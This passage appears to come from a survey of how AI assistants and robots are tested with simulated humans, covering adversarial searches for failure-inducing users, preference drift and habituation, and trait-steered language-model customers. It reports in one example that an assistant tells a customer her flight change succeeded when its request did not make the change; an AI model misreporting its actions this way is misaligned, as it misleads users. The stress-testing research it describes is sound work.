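They use a small example to show how a model that predicts behaviour better can lead to a worse inference about goals. One of three people with goal A takes a certain action, as do two of six people with goal B. An accurate model gives the action a probability of 1/3 under either goal, so an observer who assumes the goals are equally common learns nothing from seeing it. A second model keeps 1/3 for goal A but wrongly uses 2/3 for goal B. It leads the observer to favour B by two to one, which is correct because two of the three people who take the action have goal B. The model's error happens to compensate for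 the observer's false assumption.

### Sudden switches

A person's preferences or abilities can drift gradually or switch suddenly regardless of what the assistant does, and the experimenter can simulate either change with a schedule. If the assistant causes the change, the experimenter needs a rule that takes the assistant's actions as input. Simulating the learners in the bandit requires such a rule, for example, because the assistant decides which options they experience.

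*StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023) studies a robot arm that revises its estimate of what a person wants whenever the person pushes it. In the simplest case, the robot estimates a single number, and a revision helps if it goes in the right direction and covers less than twice the distance to the true value. If the estimate is 1 too low, a step of 1.5 improves it but a step of 2.5 makes it worse, so someone who pushes too hard can send the robot back and forth. The researchers trained a neural network to adjust the steps so that more of the pushes people might make would bring the estimate closer to the true value. They trained it with simulated humans whose pushes were noisy, most of whom wanted the arm either to reach a plate and avoid a cup or to do the reverse.

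They then changed the humans and measured regret, where lower is better. With humans like those in training, the new method scored 0.001 and the best of four alternatives scored 0.12. With noise and a constant bias both raised to 50% of the largest push, the scores were 0.16 and 0.44. When people's wishes were spread evenly over all possibilities, the scores were 0.12 and 0.17, and the new method no longer differed significantly from the established methods.

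In the test of changing preferences, each simulated human made two corrections for one task and then three for the other. According to VT-Collab's *StROL RAL*, the project's code repository, people could convey what they wanted more efficiently with the new method than with the alternatives. Both tasks came from the training set, so the test can show whether a robot keeps pursuing one familiar task after the person switches to another, but not whether it has trouble with an unfamiliar task. Mehta and colleagues warn that too strong an adjustment can prevent people from teaching anything outside the training set. It would also help to include a simulated human who wants the second task from the start and makes only three corrections. Comparing her with the human who switches would separate the harm done by the earlier, now misleading corrections from the difficulty of learning a task from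 only three.

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm three tasks, one of them outside the training set. The method's average regret was 1.03, compared with 2.42 and 4.90 for two existing methods, and people spent less time correcting the arm. But the researchers showed each participant the ideal motion beforehand, and the goal stayed fixed. The study therefore supports the method's robustness to real people's imperfect pushes, but it did not test what happens when people change their minds.

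*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) swaps a partner's whole strategy in the cooking game Overcooked. Its agent, TALENTS, sorts recorded play into strategy types and learns a response to each. During a game, it gives each type a weight, raises the weights of the types that predict the partner's actions well, and responds to the type with the highest weight. After every update, it redistributes 40% of the total weight equally among all the types so that no type's weight falls close to zero.

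In the test, a new partner with different habits took over halfway through a game of 2,400 steps. The researchers compared TALENTS with a version that didn't share weight among partner types, which failed to adjust and scored lower in the second half. Without sharing, a type that predicts worse than another by a constant margin for 1,200 steps, then better by the same margin, needs the remaining 1,200 steps to catch up. With sharing, it can take the lead within a few steps. But the agent may then mistake a couple of unusual moves for a new strategy, so an experimenter should also compare the two versions in games without a swap.

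The researchers then had 119 people play three four-minute rounds, each with a different agent. They slowed the agents down because people make only three or four moves in the time an agent makes ten. TALENTS earned significantly higher team scores than both other agents, and people found it more fluent and trustworthy than the simpler one. The study imposed no swap and didn't include the version without sharing, so it doesn't show that TALENTS did better because it could follow changes.

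### Drift, fatigue and habituation

An assistant that recovers from one large switch may still lag behind a slow drift. If a preference moves by 0.01 a day and the assistant closes a tenth of the gap each day, the gap grows to about 0.1 and stays there. The experimenter has to run the test until the gap stops growing and report the error over time, because an average over a short run would understate the lag.

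She also needs a realistic rate of change. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (2023) had people read and rate a series of comics, because earlier models of changing preferences lacked evidence on whether tastes shift within a short session. Ordinary rating datasets don't help much because they don't record which recommendations came before each rating.

Fatigue can be drift or something the assistant causes. A patient may tire over the day regardless of what his app does, whereas an expert may tire because a program keeps giving her cases. Habituation, in which people respond less to a prompt the more often they get it, always depends on the assistant. *StepCountJITAI* (2024) simulates it for apps that send messages to encourage walking. *Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States* (2025) describes the model: each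 message raises the person's habituation, and each day without one lowers it. The more habituated she is, the fewer extra steps she walks. Badly tailored messages also raise her risk of disengaging, and she drops out if that risk passes a threshold.

A rough calculation with the model's usual settings shows that such a test can change which of two apps looks better. Suppose each message adds 0.05 to habituation, each silent day removes a tenth of it, and a well-tailored message brings 200 extra steps multiplied by one minus habituation. An app that sends a message every day gains 1,900 steps over 50 days, because after day 20 the person ignores it completely. An app that sends one every other day gains about 3,300. If the simulated human never habituated, the daily app would have gained twice as many steps as the other.

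A test's settings can also remove the danger it should detect. *Combining LLM decision and RL action selection to improve RL policy* (2025) uses the same simulated person but sets the threshold for dropping out above 1, although the risk of disengaging runs only from 0 to 1, so nobody can drop out, however annoying the app is. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a missing response from a real user may itself be a sign of disengagement. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025) points out that sensitivity may partly return after a break, which an app that only ever sends more messages would not detect.

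Paired runs with and without the assistant can reveal whether it caused a change in preferences as well as whether it did harm, because drift and scheduled switches will appear in both runs. If a preference changes only when the assistant is active, the experimenter has to decide which version to score by, as with the naive gym member. Suppose a woman values an hour's walk at 10 and an hour's cycling at 4, and her app recommends cycling until she values it at 8 and walking at 5. By her original values, the app has replaced an activity worth 10 with one worth 4, but by her new values it has replaced one worth 5 with one worth 8. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* formally models such cases by letting the person's reward parameters change over time and the assistant's actions influence them. The experimenter can use this model to calculate both scores, and should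 report both.

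## Natural and adversarial changes in behaviour

In the experiments described so far, an experimenter chose each change to the simulated human. An assistant can also fail in ways that nobody has thought of, so some researchers use a program to search for the simulated human behaviour that causes the worst failures. Without restrictions, such a search tends to produce users who are unlikely to exist in real life. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) give the example of a user who always pushes the joystick the wrong way when steering an assistive robot arm.

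He et al. therefore developed RIGID, a method that searches for simulated humans who make a robot fail while still moving in a human-like way.

### How RIGID searches

RIGID starts with a trained robot and its training human. It then trains a new simulated human, the adversary, to maximise

−R − λD

where R is the robot's reward when it works with the adversary, D is a measure of how much the adversary's behaviour differs from the training human's, and λ sets the weight of that difference. In an invented example, the adversary can choose between three ways of moving while a robot tries to scratch her arm.

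| Behaviour | R | D | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 10 | Score at λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds her arm out as usual | 100 | 0 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Suddenly stretches her arm | 20 | 2 | −20 | −40 | −120 |
| Hits the robot | −50 | 10 | 50 | −50 | −450 |

She hits the robot when λ = 0, stretches her arm when λ = 10, and behaves as usual when λ = 50. A designer would learn most from the stretch, because a real person might do it.

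Both humans are neural networks, so D is hard to calculate directly. RIGID estimates it with a discriminator, another network that learns to tell the two humans' movements apart. The discriminator is trained to output −1 for the training human and +1 for the adversary. Training alternates between updating the adversary to worsen the robot's performance while resembling the training human, and updating the discriminator to better distinguish the two humans.

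Naturalness is how hard it is to tell a simulated human's behaviour from reference human behaviour. RIGID measures it as the share of the adversary's movements that the discriminator attributes to the training human. This is a lenient standard, because He and colleagues made errors on the training human's movements count four times as much, to keep the training stable. If the training human makes a movement with frequency p and the adversary makes it with frequency q, an ideal discriminator weighted in this way outputs

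(q − 4p) / (q + 4p)

which is negative, and so counts as natural, whenever q is less than 4p. If the training human has her arm fully stretched 10% of the time, the adversary could stretch hers almost 40% of the time without any of it counting as unnatural.

Each value of λ produces one adversary, which RIGID plots as a point. The horizontal axis shows naturalness, and the vertical axis shows how badly the robot did, on a scale from 0 to 1. The frontier joins the outermost points, which are the adversaries that no other adversary beats on both measures. RIGID uses the area under the frontier to summarise robustness, and a smaller area means a more robust robot.

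Naturalness can jump as λ rises. In the example, the adversary switches from hitting to stretching at λ = 8.75 and from stretching to normal behaviour at λ = 40. RIGID therefore first trains an adversary at each of several values of λ, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.00001 to 10. It then finds the two values between which naturalness changed most, spreads new values between them, and repeats. He and colleagues ran three rounds of six values with each of three random seeds, training 54 adversaries per robot. This took 648 hours of processor-core time.

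### Failures in the itch-scratching task

In the simulated task, a seated person has an itch at one of two points on her arm, and only she knows which. An episode has 100 steps and represents about 15 seconds. The robot succeeds if it keeps up meaningful contact with the itch for 25 steps, and it loses reward for touching her anywhere else.

He and colleagues trained a human and a robot together, then froze the human and trained a new robot to help it. The new robot succeeded nearly 100% of the time with that human. RIGID found many adversaries with a naturalness between 0.4 and 0.8 that made the robot fail.

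He and colleagues then compared four ways of training the robot. Population training uses three simulated humans instead of one. PALM uses a wide range of human behaviours and learns a compact description of them, so that the robot can adapt to a new person. For the last method, they chose the adversaries that had most reduced the ordinary robot's performance, among those with a naturalness between 0.2 and 0.8. They then trained that robot further, with these adversaries making up 15% of the people it met.

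| Training method | Area under the frontier (lower is better) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.630 | 1.0 |
| Population | 0.584 | 0.83 |
| PALM | 0.668 | 0.95 |
| Retraining on found failures | 0.473 | 1.0 |

According to the paper's text, the existing robust methods improved on ordinary training, but in the table PALM has a larger area and a lower success rate than ordinary training. PALM was trained with humans who had itches anywhere on either arm instead of at two fixed points, so it had learned a broader task, which may explain the difference. The difference could also be chance, because the table gives one area per method with no margin of error, and robots with the same training but different seeds had different areas.

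Population training reduced the area, but the robot then failed in 17% of ordinary episodes, which is a poor trade-off if most users move normally.

Retraining looks best on both measures, but the comparison favours it because the same kind of search supplied its training examples and scored the result. The score measures more than memory, since each robot has its own frontier. But a search with the same objective and the same kind of discriminator will probably look for similar weaknesses, and only the retrained robot had been trained against them. A different search would give a fairer comparison. He and colleagues had one that replaces the discriminator with a direct statistical comparison of two sets of movements. On ordinary robots, it found some failures that the discriminator-based search had missed.

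### Testing the frontier with people

He and colleagues conclude that RIGID provides a measure of robustness "predictive of deployment performance". Their main evidence is a virtual-reality study of two robots that had the same ordinary training but different seeds. Eight people who had never interacted with the robot in virtual reality let each robot scratch a virtual itch. One of the researchers then acted as an expert adversary and tried to get hit by the robots. Every result, including the expert's, fell below the frontier, so at any given level of naturalness RIGID had found a worse result than people produced. The expert also found the robot with the larger area easier to break, and could send it into an unstable spin just by extending an arm.

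This is encouraging, but a random ranking of two robots would be correct half the time. With four robots, the chance would be only 1 in 24. The sample of eight novices is also small. Even if 31% of people would cause failures beyond the frontier, there would be a 5% chance of finding none among eight. The researchers had also shown the novices three episodes with the simulated human and asked them to make similar movements in their own way, which probably made their behaviour less varied.

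Points below the frontier also don't show how often people cause failures. The area gives equal weight to every level of naturalness, however common it is among users. Suppose one robot fails completely with anyone whose naturalness is below 0.5 but has a damage score of 0.1 with everyone else, while another scores 0.5 with everyone. The first has an area of 0.55 and the second 0.50. If all real users have a naturalness above 0.5, the first robot is much safer despite its larger area. He and colleagues recommend looking at the full curve as well as the area.

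Another study tested whether the naturalness score agrees with human judgement. Fifteen people saw the simulated human's original movements, then compared a RIGID movement with a participant's movement that had a similar naturalness score. They saw no large difference in how closely the two resembled the original. In two further studies with five people each, judges rated movements with higher damage scores as more dangerous, and movements with higher naturalness scores as closer to the original.

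These judgements suggest that the two axes measure roughly what they are supposed to. But the original was a simulation, consisting of 40 episodes, or ten minutes, of a human model that had learned to move by cooperating with a robot. A movement therefore counts as natural if it resembles the model's, even if no person would make it, and a common human movement counts as unnatural if the model never learned it. He and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using recordings of people instead. The discriminator also has no memory and scores each moment separately, so it may rate every pose as normal when someone holds out her arm and pulls it back ten times in a row.

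The studies with people did not include the retrained robot, so they can't show whether its smaller area made it safer. To find out, researchers could let people use robots trained in all four ways and compare each robot's area with how often that robot hurts them.

### Failures that no robot could prevent

RIGID's vertical axis depends only on the robot's reward, so a robot can score badly for failures that no robot could have prevented. If the adversary keeps her arm behind her back, even an oracle assistant cannot scratch it. Some of the failures were avoidable, since retraining reduced the area from 0.630 to 0.473 without lowering the success rate. The remaining 0.473 may include unavoidable failures. An experimenter can check a particular failure by training a robot for that adversary and seeing whether it does better.

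Another solution is to forbid sabotage from the start. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) require that the adversary's behaviour be the best response to at least one possible partner. In their small example, the tested agent chooses A or B and its partner chooses C, D or E. Both lose a point whenever the partner chooses E, so an unrestricted adversary always chooses it, and the agent can learn nothing useful. The rule excludes E, which is never the best choice with any partner. If the agent always plays A, the adversary now plays D, the best response to an agent that plays B. The agent can respond by playing A and B equally often, which guarantees it an average score of at least 0.5 with any partner who obeys the rule.

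For larger problems, Lauffer and colleagues train each adversary with a partner called a manipulator. The adversary learns only to do well with its manipulator, while the manipulator changes its own behaviour so that what the adversary learns will work badly with the tested agent. One version of the method looks for partners with whom the tested agent does badly but a second agent does well, which shows that the failure was avoidable.

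This rule needs no recordings of people, and it allows some realistic mistakes. The woman who steers her new wheelchair with habits from her old one would pass, because her pushes would be right for an assistant that interpreted them as the old chair did. But the rule would exclude someone with a tremor if her jerks are never the best response to any partner, even though an assistive robot has to cope with her. A test of naturalness would admit her only if the reference movements include tremors. An experimenter could run both kinds of search and examine the failures that only one of them finds.

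### Searching for varied failures

RIGID finds one adversary for each value of λ and may miss other serious failures. Suppose the adversary in the invented example could also grab the robot's wrist, with R = 0 and D = 5. Grabbing is more natural than hitting and worse for the robot than stretching, but at every λ one of the other behaviours scores better, so RIGID would never find it.

Quality-diversity search is designed to keep such cases. It divides scenarios into cells by features the designer cares about and looks for the worst scenario in each cell, rather than a single worst one overall. Fontaine and Nikolaidis used it to test a robot arm that a user steers towards one of several bottles with a joystick. The robot infers from the joystick movements which bottle the user wants and helps the user reach it. One of their grids had 25 intervals for the distance between the bottles and 100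 for how far the user strayed from a straight path.

The algorithm, MAP-Elites, starts with 100 random scenarios. Each specifies where the bottles stand and how far the user strays sideways, up to 5 cm, at each of five points along her path. The program simulates every scenario for at most 10 seconds and puts it in the matching cell. Then it repeatedly picks a stored scenario at random, changes it slightly and simulates the result. The new scenario goes into its matching cell if that cell is empty or if the robot took longer than in the scenario already there.

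Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared MAP-Elites with random sampling and with CMA-ES, an optimiser that searches for the worst scenario. Each method generated 10,000 scenarios per run. The table shows the percentage of cells filled, averaged over five runs. The first column uses an estimate of the user's rationality, the β of the Boltzmann model, in place of her straying.

| Search method | Distance and rationality, two bottles | Distance and straying, two bottles | Distance and straying, three bottles |
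|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 22.3% | 48.4% | 41.9% |
| CMA-ES | 24.8% | 38.9% | 34.5% |
| MAP-Elites | 62.8% | 63.0% | 57.4% |

Random sampling does badly because it rarely produces extreme users. To stay close to the straight path, a simulated user has to stray very little at all five points. The square root of the sum of the five squared distances falls below 1 cm in only about one in 19,000 random scenarios.

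In the most surprising failure, a simulated user steered almost perfectly towards a bottle that stood directly behind another, and the robot stopped at the nearer one. The robot's program lowered the remaining cost of reaching a bottle once the arm was close to it. As the arm passed near the first bottle, the program therefore assigned a high probability to that bottle being the user's goal. The user's pushes also became weaker as the arm approached the next point on her path, so the robot's movement cancelled them out. When Fontaine and Nikolaidis removed the fall in cost near a bottle, the robot reached the right one.

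This failure depends partly on the simulated human. Fontaine and Nikolaidis confirmed that a user who pushed as hard as possible could free the arm, so a real person would eventually get her bottle, though she would have to push hard against the robot.

They also tested a simpler kind of assistance that averages the user's command with the robot's. The search found collisions even when the user was nearly perfect. If the user steers left around an obstacle and the robot steers right, each path is safe, but their average leads straight into the obstacle.

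The researchers reproduced some of the failures with a real arm and joystick. This shows that the failures are not artefacts of the simulator, but it doesn't show how often users would cause them. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest placing objects as in the failure scenarios and observing whether people act as the search's users did. This would test whether those users behave naturally, which their method doesn't measure.

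A search that finds no failures in part of a grid may have missed them. Fontaine and Nikolaidis found that the robot worked efficiently when the bottles were far apart and the user was nearly perfect. *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) used a stronger search on the same kind of task and found failures under those conditions too.

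Their search uses a surrogate, a neural network that quickly predicts how a scenario will turn out. It searches thousands of scenarios using these predictions, runs the most promising ones in the full simulator, and trains the surrogate on the results, which corrects the prediction errors that the search has been exploiting. The surrogate saved computing time when each simulation took a couple of minutes, but not when it took a few seconds.

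Bhatt and colleagues also studied a longer task, in which a person sticks labels on packages while a robot stamps them. In one failure, the robot predicted that the person probably wouldn't go to the package nearest the robot, so it moved toward that package. She did go there, and the robot had to turn all the way back. In another, the robot inferred the person's goal correctly but took a long detour because its arm was close to its joint limits. A designer who saw only the delays might have blamed the human model for both.

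A person copied the simulated human's movements to recreate four of the failures with a real robot arm. Bhatt and colleagues note that a study in which people used the robot freely would need very many participants to observe such rare events. For example, if a failure happens once in 1,000 sessions, an experimenter needs about 3,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

One experiment searched over the person's speed and rationality as well as the positions of the objects. These settings change the strength of a trait but not the type of human model. In *Human irrationality*, getting the type wrong often did more damage than getting the strength wrong.

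A robot's surroundings can matter as much as the person it assists. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) describes an imaginary cooking robot that does well in a user study and then goes to a home where the stove is far from the sink. It picks up a pot of boiling water, reaches its strength limit while stretching towards the stove, and drops the pot. The use of quality diversity optimization to generate test scenarios has since spread to robots controlled by large models that take in images and instructions, as in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026).

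### When a small error has a large effect

An adversary with a naturalness of 0.8 moves much like the training human but can still make the robot fail, partly because small differences add up over time. If the adversary makes an unusual movement in only 1% of steps, about 63% of 100-step episodes will contain at least one. If one such movement is enough to make the robot fail, the robot will fail in most episodes.

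A small error in the human model can also mislead an assistant about what the person wants. In an extreme case constructed by Hong and colleagues, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and an observer tries to infer θ, which is near 0 if she prefers low numbers and near 1 if she prefers high ones. The observer assumes Boltzmann choice, which is correct with one exception. If her θ is below 0.001, she is about a billion times as likely as the model predicts to choose from a tiny interval next to 1. The interval can be so narrow that she still chooses from it only once in a thousand times, so the model is almost perfect on average. But if the observer sees her choose 1, he will infer that θ is near 1 when it is near 0.

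Their theorem generalises this example. For any observed actions in a problem where actions vary continuously, there is a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose true reward parameters are far from the inferred ones. The proof constructs a person who is biased at exactly the observed actions. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely, because there is no reason for real biases to coincide with the actions an observer happened to see. An adversarial search does make them coincide, because it trains the simulated human on the robot's weak points. Finding a failure near the training human therefore shows that such a person is possible, but gives little indication of how common such people are.

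Hong and colleagues' more hopeful result, that the expected error grows at most in proportion to the model's error, requires behaviour to depend regularly on the reward. This condition can fail without any contrived bias. In one of their small grid worlds, the value of going up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ, so it is 8 whether θ is 2 or 8. If the other moves are also worth the same in both cases, an observer who sees the person go up cannot tell the two values of θ apart. A tiny error in the model can then move the best estimate from 2 to 8. This would affect an assistant that keeps both possibilities open less than one that commits to the more likely value.

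The researchers used data from people to test whether a small error in the observer's model of the human could cause a large error in inference. They collected games of Lunar Lander from ten players, many of whom crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players and treated it as the true human. The observer's model began as a nearly perfect player, and they gradually mixed in more of the imitation. As the model came closer to the imitated human, the error in the inferred landing site fell, and no small error in the model caused a large one in the inference.

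The experiment supports the view that improving a human model usually improves what an assistant infers from it. But mixing two players changes the model in the same proportion everywhere, so the experiment could not have revealed the small, targeted errors that an adversarial search exploits.

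## Language models as simulated users

The Boltzmann formula requires listing every action the user could take and calculating the value of each. This is possible for a joystick with a few positions, but not for a chatbot, where the user can type anything. Researchers therefore test conversational assistants with a user simulator, a language model that writes the user's messages.

The experimenter gives the simulated user a goal, such as moving several flights from business class to economy, and hides it from the assistant. The two programs then exchange messages until the simulated user ends the conversation or they reach a limit. If the task has a definite result, such as a changed booking, the experimenter can check whether it happened. Otherwise, another language model often acts as a judge, reading the conversation and the hidden goal and giving a score.

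The simulated user that is easiest to build is a role-player, an ordinary chat model prompted to act as a user. It needs no data from people. But *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that role-players tend to write more predictable, cooperative and well-organised messages than people do. The alternative is to fine-tune a model, training it further on real users' messages so that it learns to write what a person would write next. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) fine-tunes a separate simulator on each person's messages, using fewer than 1,000 examples per person. It scores each simulator by how often a judge who sees a message from the simulator and one from the person mistakes the simulator's for the person's.

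### Perturbations without a unit

An instruction to be "very impatient" has no defined size, unlike a change in the discount factor. One language model may respond by writing curtly, which still gives the assistant time to finish the job, while another may leave the conversation before the assistant can finish.

*AgentWorld* (2026), a system for testing assistants with different personalities, gives each simulated user trait scores between 0 and 1, which the tester can draw from a chosen distribution. A user with an agreeableness of 0.1, for example, is confrontational. But the program turns each score into a description at one of five levels, from very low to very high. The scores rank users but don't measure how far apart they are, so a drop from 0.9 to 0.7 may change the messages much more or much less than a drop from 0.3 to 0.1.

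Experimenters can still combine such traits systematically. *ECom-Bench* (2025) tested GPT-4o on 20 customer-support tasks with a simulated customer who was calm or angry, patient or impatient, and clear or vague. With a calm, patient and clear customer, 58.3% of single attempts succeeded. Anger alone lowered this by 3.3 percentage points, impatience by 10.2 and vagueness by 13.3. If these losses added up, 31.5% of attempts would succeed with a customer who had all three traits, but 40.0% did. The result is uncertain because each task accounts for 5 points. *ECom-Bench* also selected tasks that the traits affected strongly, so typical tasks would probably show smaller losses.

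A simulated customer who was angry and vague got help 45.0% of the time, the same rate as one who was calm and vague. Perhaps the assistant handled the anger well, or perhaps the language model playing the customer stopped sounding angry once it also had to be vague. Both explanations fit the score, so an experimenter also has to check that each trait is present in the conversation.

A trait should also affect what a simulated user does. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) gives a language model a complete personal profile and an everyday task that never mentions the trait being tested, then records whether the model's decisions fit the trait. A test of impatience could check whether a simulated customer abandons a slow process, which is better evidence than whether she sounds annoyed.

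### Traits as directions in a network

*Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) introduces TraitBasis, a method meant to control traits more precisely by changing a language model's activations while it writes. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model's network produces for every word or piece of a word it processes. The researchers assume that each trait corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists.

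To find the direction for impatience, they write pairs of conversations in which the user has the same goal and understanding but is much more impatient in one than in the other. They run each conversation through the model and average its activations at one layer. Then they calculate

v = average of (activations for the impatient user − activations for the patient user)

Whatever the two conversations in a pair share, such as their subject, tends to cancel out. While the simulated user is writing, the program replaces the activations h at that layer with

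h + αv

where α sets the strength of the trait. In a made-up network with two activations, if the impatient conversations average (3, 1) and the patient ones (1, 2), then v is (2, −1). With α = 0.5, the program would change activations of (4, 4) to (5, 3.5).

He, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report in the conference version of their paper that one pair of conversations was too few and that more than four pairs brought little further improvement. Five people compared ten-turn conversations and chose, for each trait, the layer with the most obvious effect. To give a simulated user two traits, the program adds the two traits' directions, each multiplied by its own strength.

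Doubling the strength α doubles the shift in the activations but doesn't necessarily make the simulated user twice as impatient, so α doesn't define the size of a trait as a discount factor does. People still have to read the conversations to find out what a given strength does. In the study, human readers compared TraitBasis with a prompt and with a model fine-tuned on customer messages labelled by trait.

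| | TraitBasis | Fine-tuning | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers can tell high intensity from low | 97.5% | 95.0% | 75.0% |
| Trait fades over ten turns | 22.9% | 65.7% | 94.3% |
| Trait grows stronger | 52.4% | 29.4% | 4.4% |
| Trait stays the same | 24.8% | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| Readers recognise both of two combined traits | 62.5% | 51.9% | 37.9% |

This fading of traits is a serious problem for tests that rely on prompts. If a customer who starts out sceptical soon becomes agreeable, an assistant may succeed because the perturbation has worn off. TraitBasis greatly reduces the fading, but in about half of its conversations the trait grows stronger, which He, Kumar and colleagues consider realistic. A customer set to medium impatience may therefore not stay at that level, whereas a simulated patient's discount factor changes only when the experimenter changes it.

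When a prompt asks a simulated user to show two traits, one may barely appear. In conversations prompted for impatience and incoherence, human readers found impatience every time but incoherence in only 2.5%, so a test of the combination would almost always have tested impatience alone. With TraitBasis, they found incoherence in 42.5% of conversations. Using another language model to check the conversations may not reveal the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet, also used as a judge, identified both traits in 70.4% of the prompted conversations and 21.7% of the TraitBasis ones, nearly the reverse of what the human readers found.

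### Difficult customers

He, Kumar and colleagues then used TraitBasis to alter τ-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an assistant follows a company's rules and uses software tools to read and change the company's records. They replaced the usual simulated customer with a steered version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, and added 35 tasks in telecommunications and remote healthcare to the existing airline and retail tasks. They called the result τ-Trait. The table shows the percentage fall in performance from each trait, averaged over four assistants (GLM-4.5, GPT-4o, Kimi K2 and GPT-5).

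| Customer's trait | Airline | Retail | Telecom and telehealth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion | 12.7 | 32.4 | 19.7 | 21.6 |
| Impatience | 11.5 | 30.6 | 11.8 | 17.9 |
| Scepticism | 13.0 | 18.6 | 11.7 | 14.4 |
| Incoherence | 10.9 | 18.3 | 7.3 | 12.1 |

Confusion lowered performance the most on average and was the worst trait in seven of the twelve combinations of assistant and subject area. The largest single fall was 62.6%, for GPT-5 with impatient retail customers. GLM-4.5's performance in retail fell by only 2.1% on average. An experimenter who tested one trait with one assistant could therefore reach very different conclusions about how much difficult customers matter, depending on which trait and assistant they chose.

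The paper's 2025 abstract gives an average fall of 2% to 30%, while the 2026 abstract gives 4% to 20%. The 2025 range matches the smallest and largest averages within a subject area for GLM-4.5, GPT-4o and Kimi K2. Nothing in the 2026 results table clearly produces the newer range. That table includes GPT-5, whose average fall in retail was 39.6%. Averaging by assistant gives 7% to 27%, by subject area 12% to 25%, and by trait 12% to 22%. The 2026 text also still gives the largest fall as 46%, for Kimi K2 with confused retail customers, although the figure for GPT-5 is 62.6%. Perhaps the researchers did not fully update the text when they added GPT-5, but that wouldn't explain the new range.

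Some failures are clearly the assistant's fault. In one example, a sceptical airline customer gives her details and asks to move to economy. The assistant sends the airline's system a request that still specifies business class, then tells her the change has gone through. But steering could also make a customer forget her goal or leave too soon, and then even an oracle assistant would fail. Comparing success with and without the trait can't separate these causes. An experimenter could have skilled people serve the steered customers to see how many tasks are still possible.

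The choice of language model to simulate the user also affects the agent's success. Before any steering, GPT-4o completed 55% of the telecom tasks when Llama played the customer and 44% when another copy of GPT-4o did. Chance may explain part of this difference, since there are few telecom tasks. Still, the relative drop of a fifth is larger than the average effect of the four traits on GPT-4o in the two new areas (12.8%).

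In a further test, steered models reworded 200 tasks in which an assistant has to call the right software functions. Sceptical wording lowered Kimi K2's score by 80%, and confused wording lowered GPT-4o's by 68%. The rewording was meant to preserve what each task asked for, but if a request lost a necessary detail, even a robust assistant would have scored lower.

### One assistant, four training users

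Suh and colleagues varied the simulated user in training rather than in testing, to find out how much that choice affects the way real people later judge the assistant. Each training run started from the same small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and used the same judges and training method, so only the simulated user differed. All four simulated users were built on the same larger, 14-billion-parameter model.

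The goals came from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. A language model summarised what the person in each conversation wanted. The simulated user received this summary, while the assistant saw only the messages. The simulated conversations lasted at most five turns, as do 91% of those in WildChat. Two language models that knew the goal rated each whole conversation from 0 to 10, and reinforcement learning trained the assistant to raise the average rating.

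The simplest role-player makes up every message, following a prompt whose instructions include not being too detailed. The second starts with a real person's opening message and makes up the rest. The third also receives a randomly chosen description of its behaviour, such as expecting fast answers. For the fourth simulated user, the researchers fine-tuned the model on messages people wrote in WildChat. They fine-tuned a fifth on conversations from a different period with different chatbots, and used it only for testing.

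They then ran a cross-model test. The table gives the judges' ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, with a row for each assistant and a column for each test user. The margins of error are between 0.2 and 0.4.

| Assistant trained with | Simplest role-player | Role-player with real opening | Role-player with descriptions | Fine-tuned user | Second fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one (untrained) | 68.5 | 63.3 | 63.1 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
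| Simplest role-player | 88.5 | 82.9 | 79.8 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Role-player with real opening | 87.6 | 86.8 | 82.0 | 78.2 | 74.7 |
| Role-player with descriptions | 87.6 | 86.3 | 83.8 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 87.5 | 84.8 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

The four trained assistants scored within 1.1 points of each other when tested with the simplest role-player, but their scores ranged from 72.9 to 82.5 with the fine-tuned user. A developer who tested only with that role-player would have concluded that the choice of training user hardly mattered, just as testing with the Bigram user in 2005 hid the weakness of the Bigram strategy.

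The fine-tuned users are harder to help than the role-players, because they withhold information and write ambiguous messages, while the role-players cooperate. To compare results across simulated users, one can divide each assistant's gain over the untrained assistant by the largest gain any assistant achieved with the same user. The assistant trained with the simplest role-player achieved 99% of the largest gain with that role-player, but only 56% with the fine-tuned user. Real opening messages raised the 56% to 80%, and descriptions raised it to 90%.

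The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user had the highest score in every column, though its lead over the assistant trained with the simplest role-player (88.7 against 88.5) is within the margin of error. With the second fine-tuned user, which no assistant had trained with, it led the next best assistant by 6 points, so its advantage doesn't come just from being tested with the user it trained on.

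### Longer conversations and larger simulators

Suh and colleagues also compared how two assistants performed in conversations of different lengths. One was trained with the fine-tuned user and the other with the role-player that starts from a real message. Both scored about as well in long conversations as in short ones when the role-player was the test user. With the fine-tuned user as the test user, both did worse in longer conversations, and the assistant trained with the role-player declined much more steeply.

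The researchers compare this to the way errors build up once an agent meets situations unlike its training. Suppose someone asks for a blog post, then complains that it doesn't sound like her but doesn't explain what would. A cooperative role-player would have explained. An assistant trained only with such role-players may respond badly to the complaint, prompting a reply from her that is even less like anything in its training.

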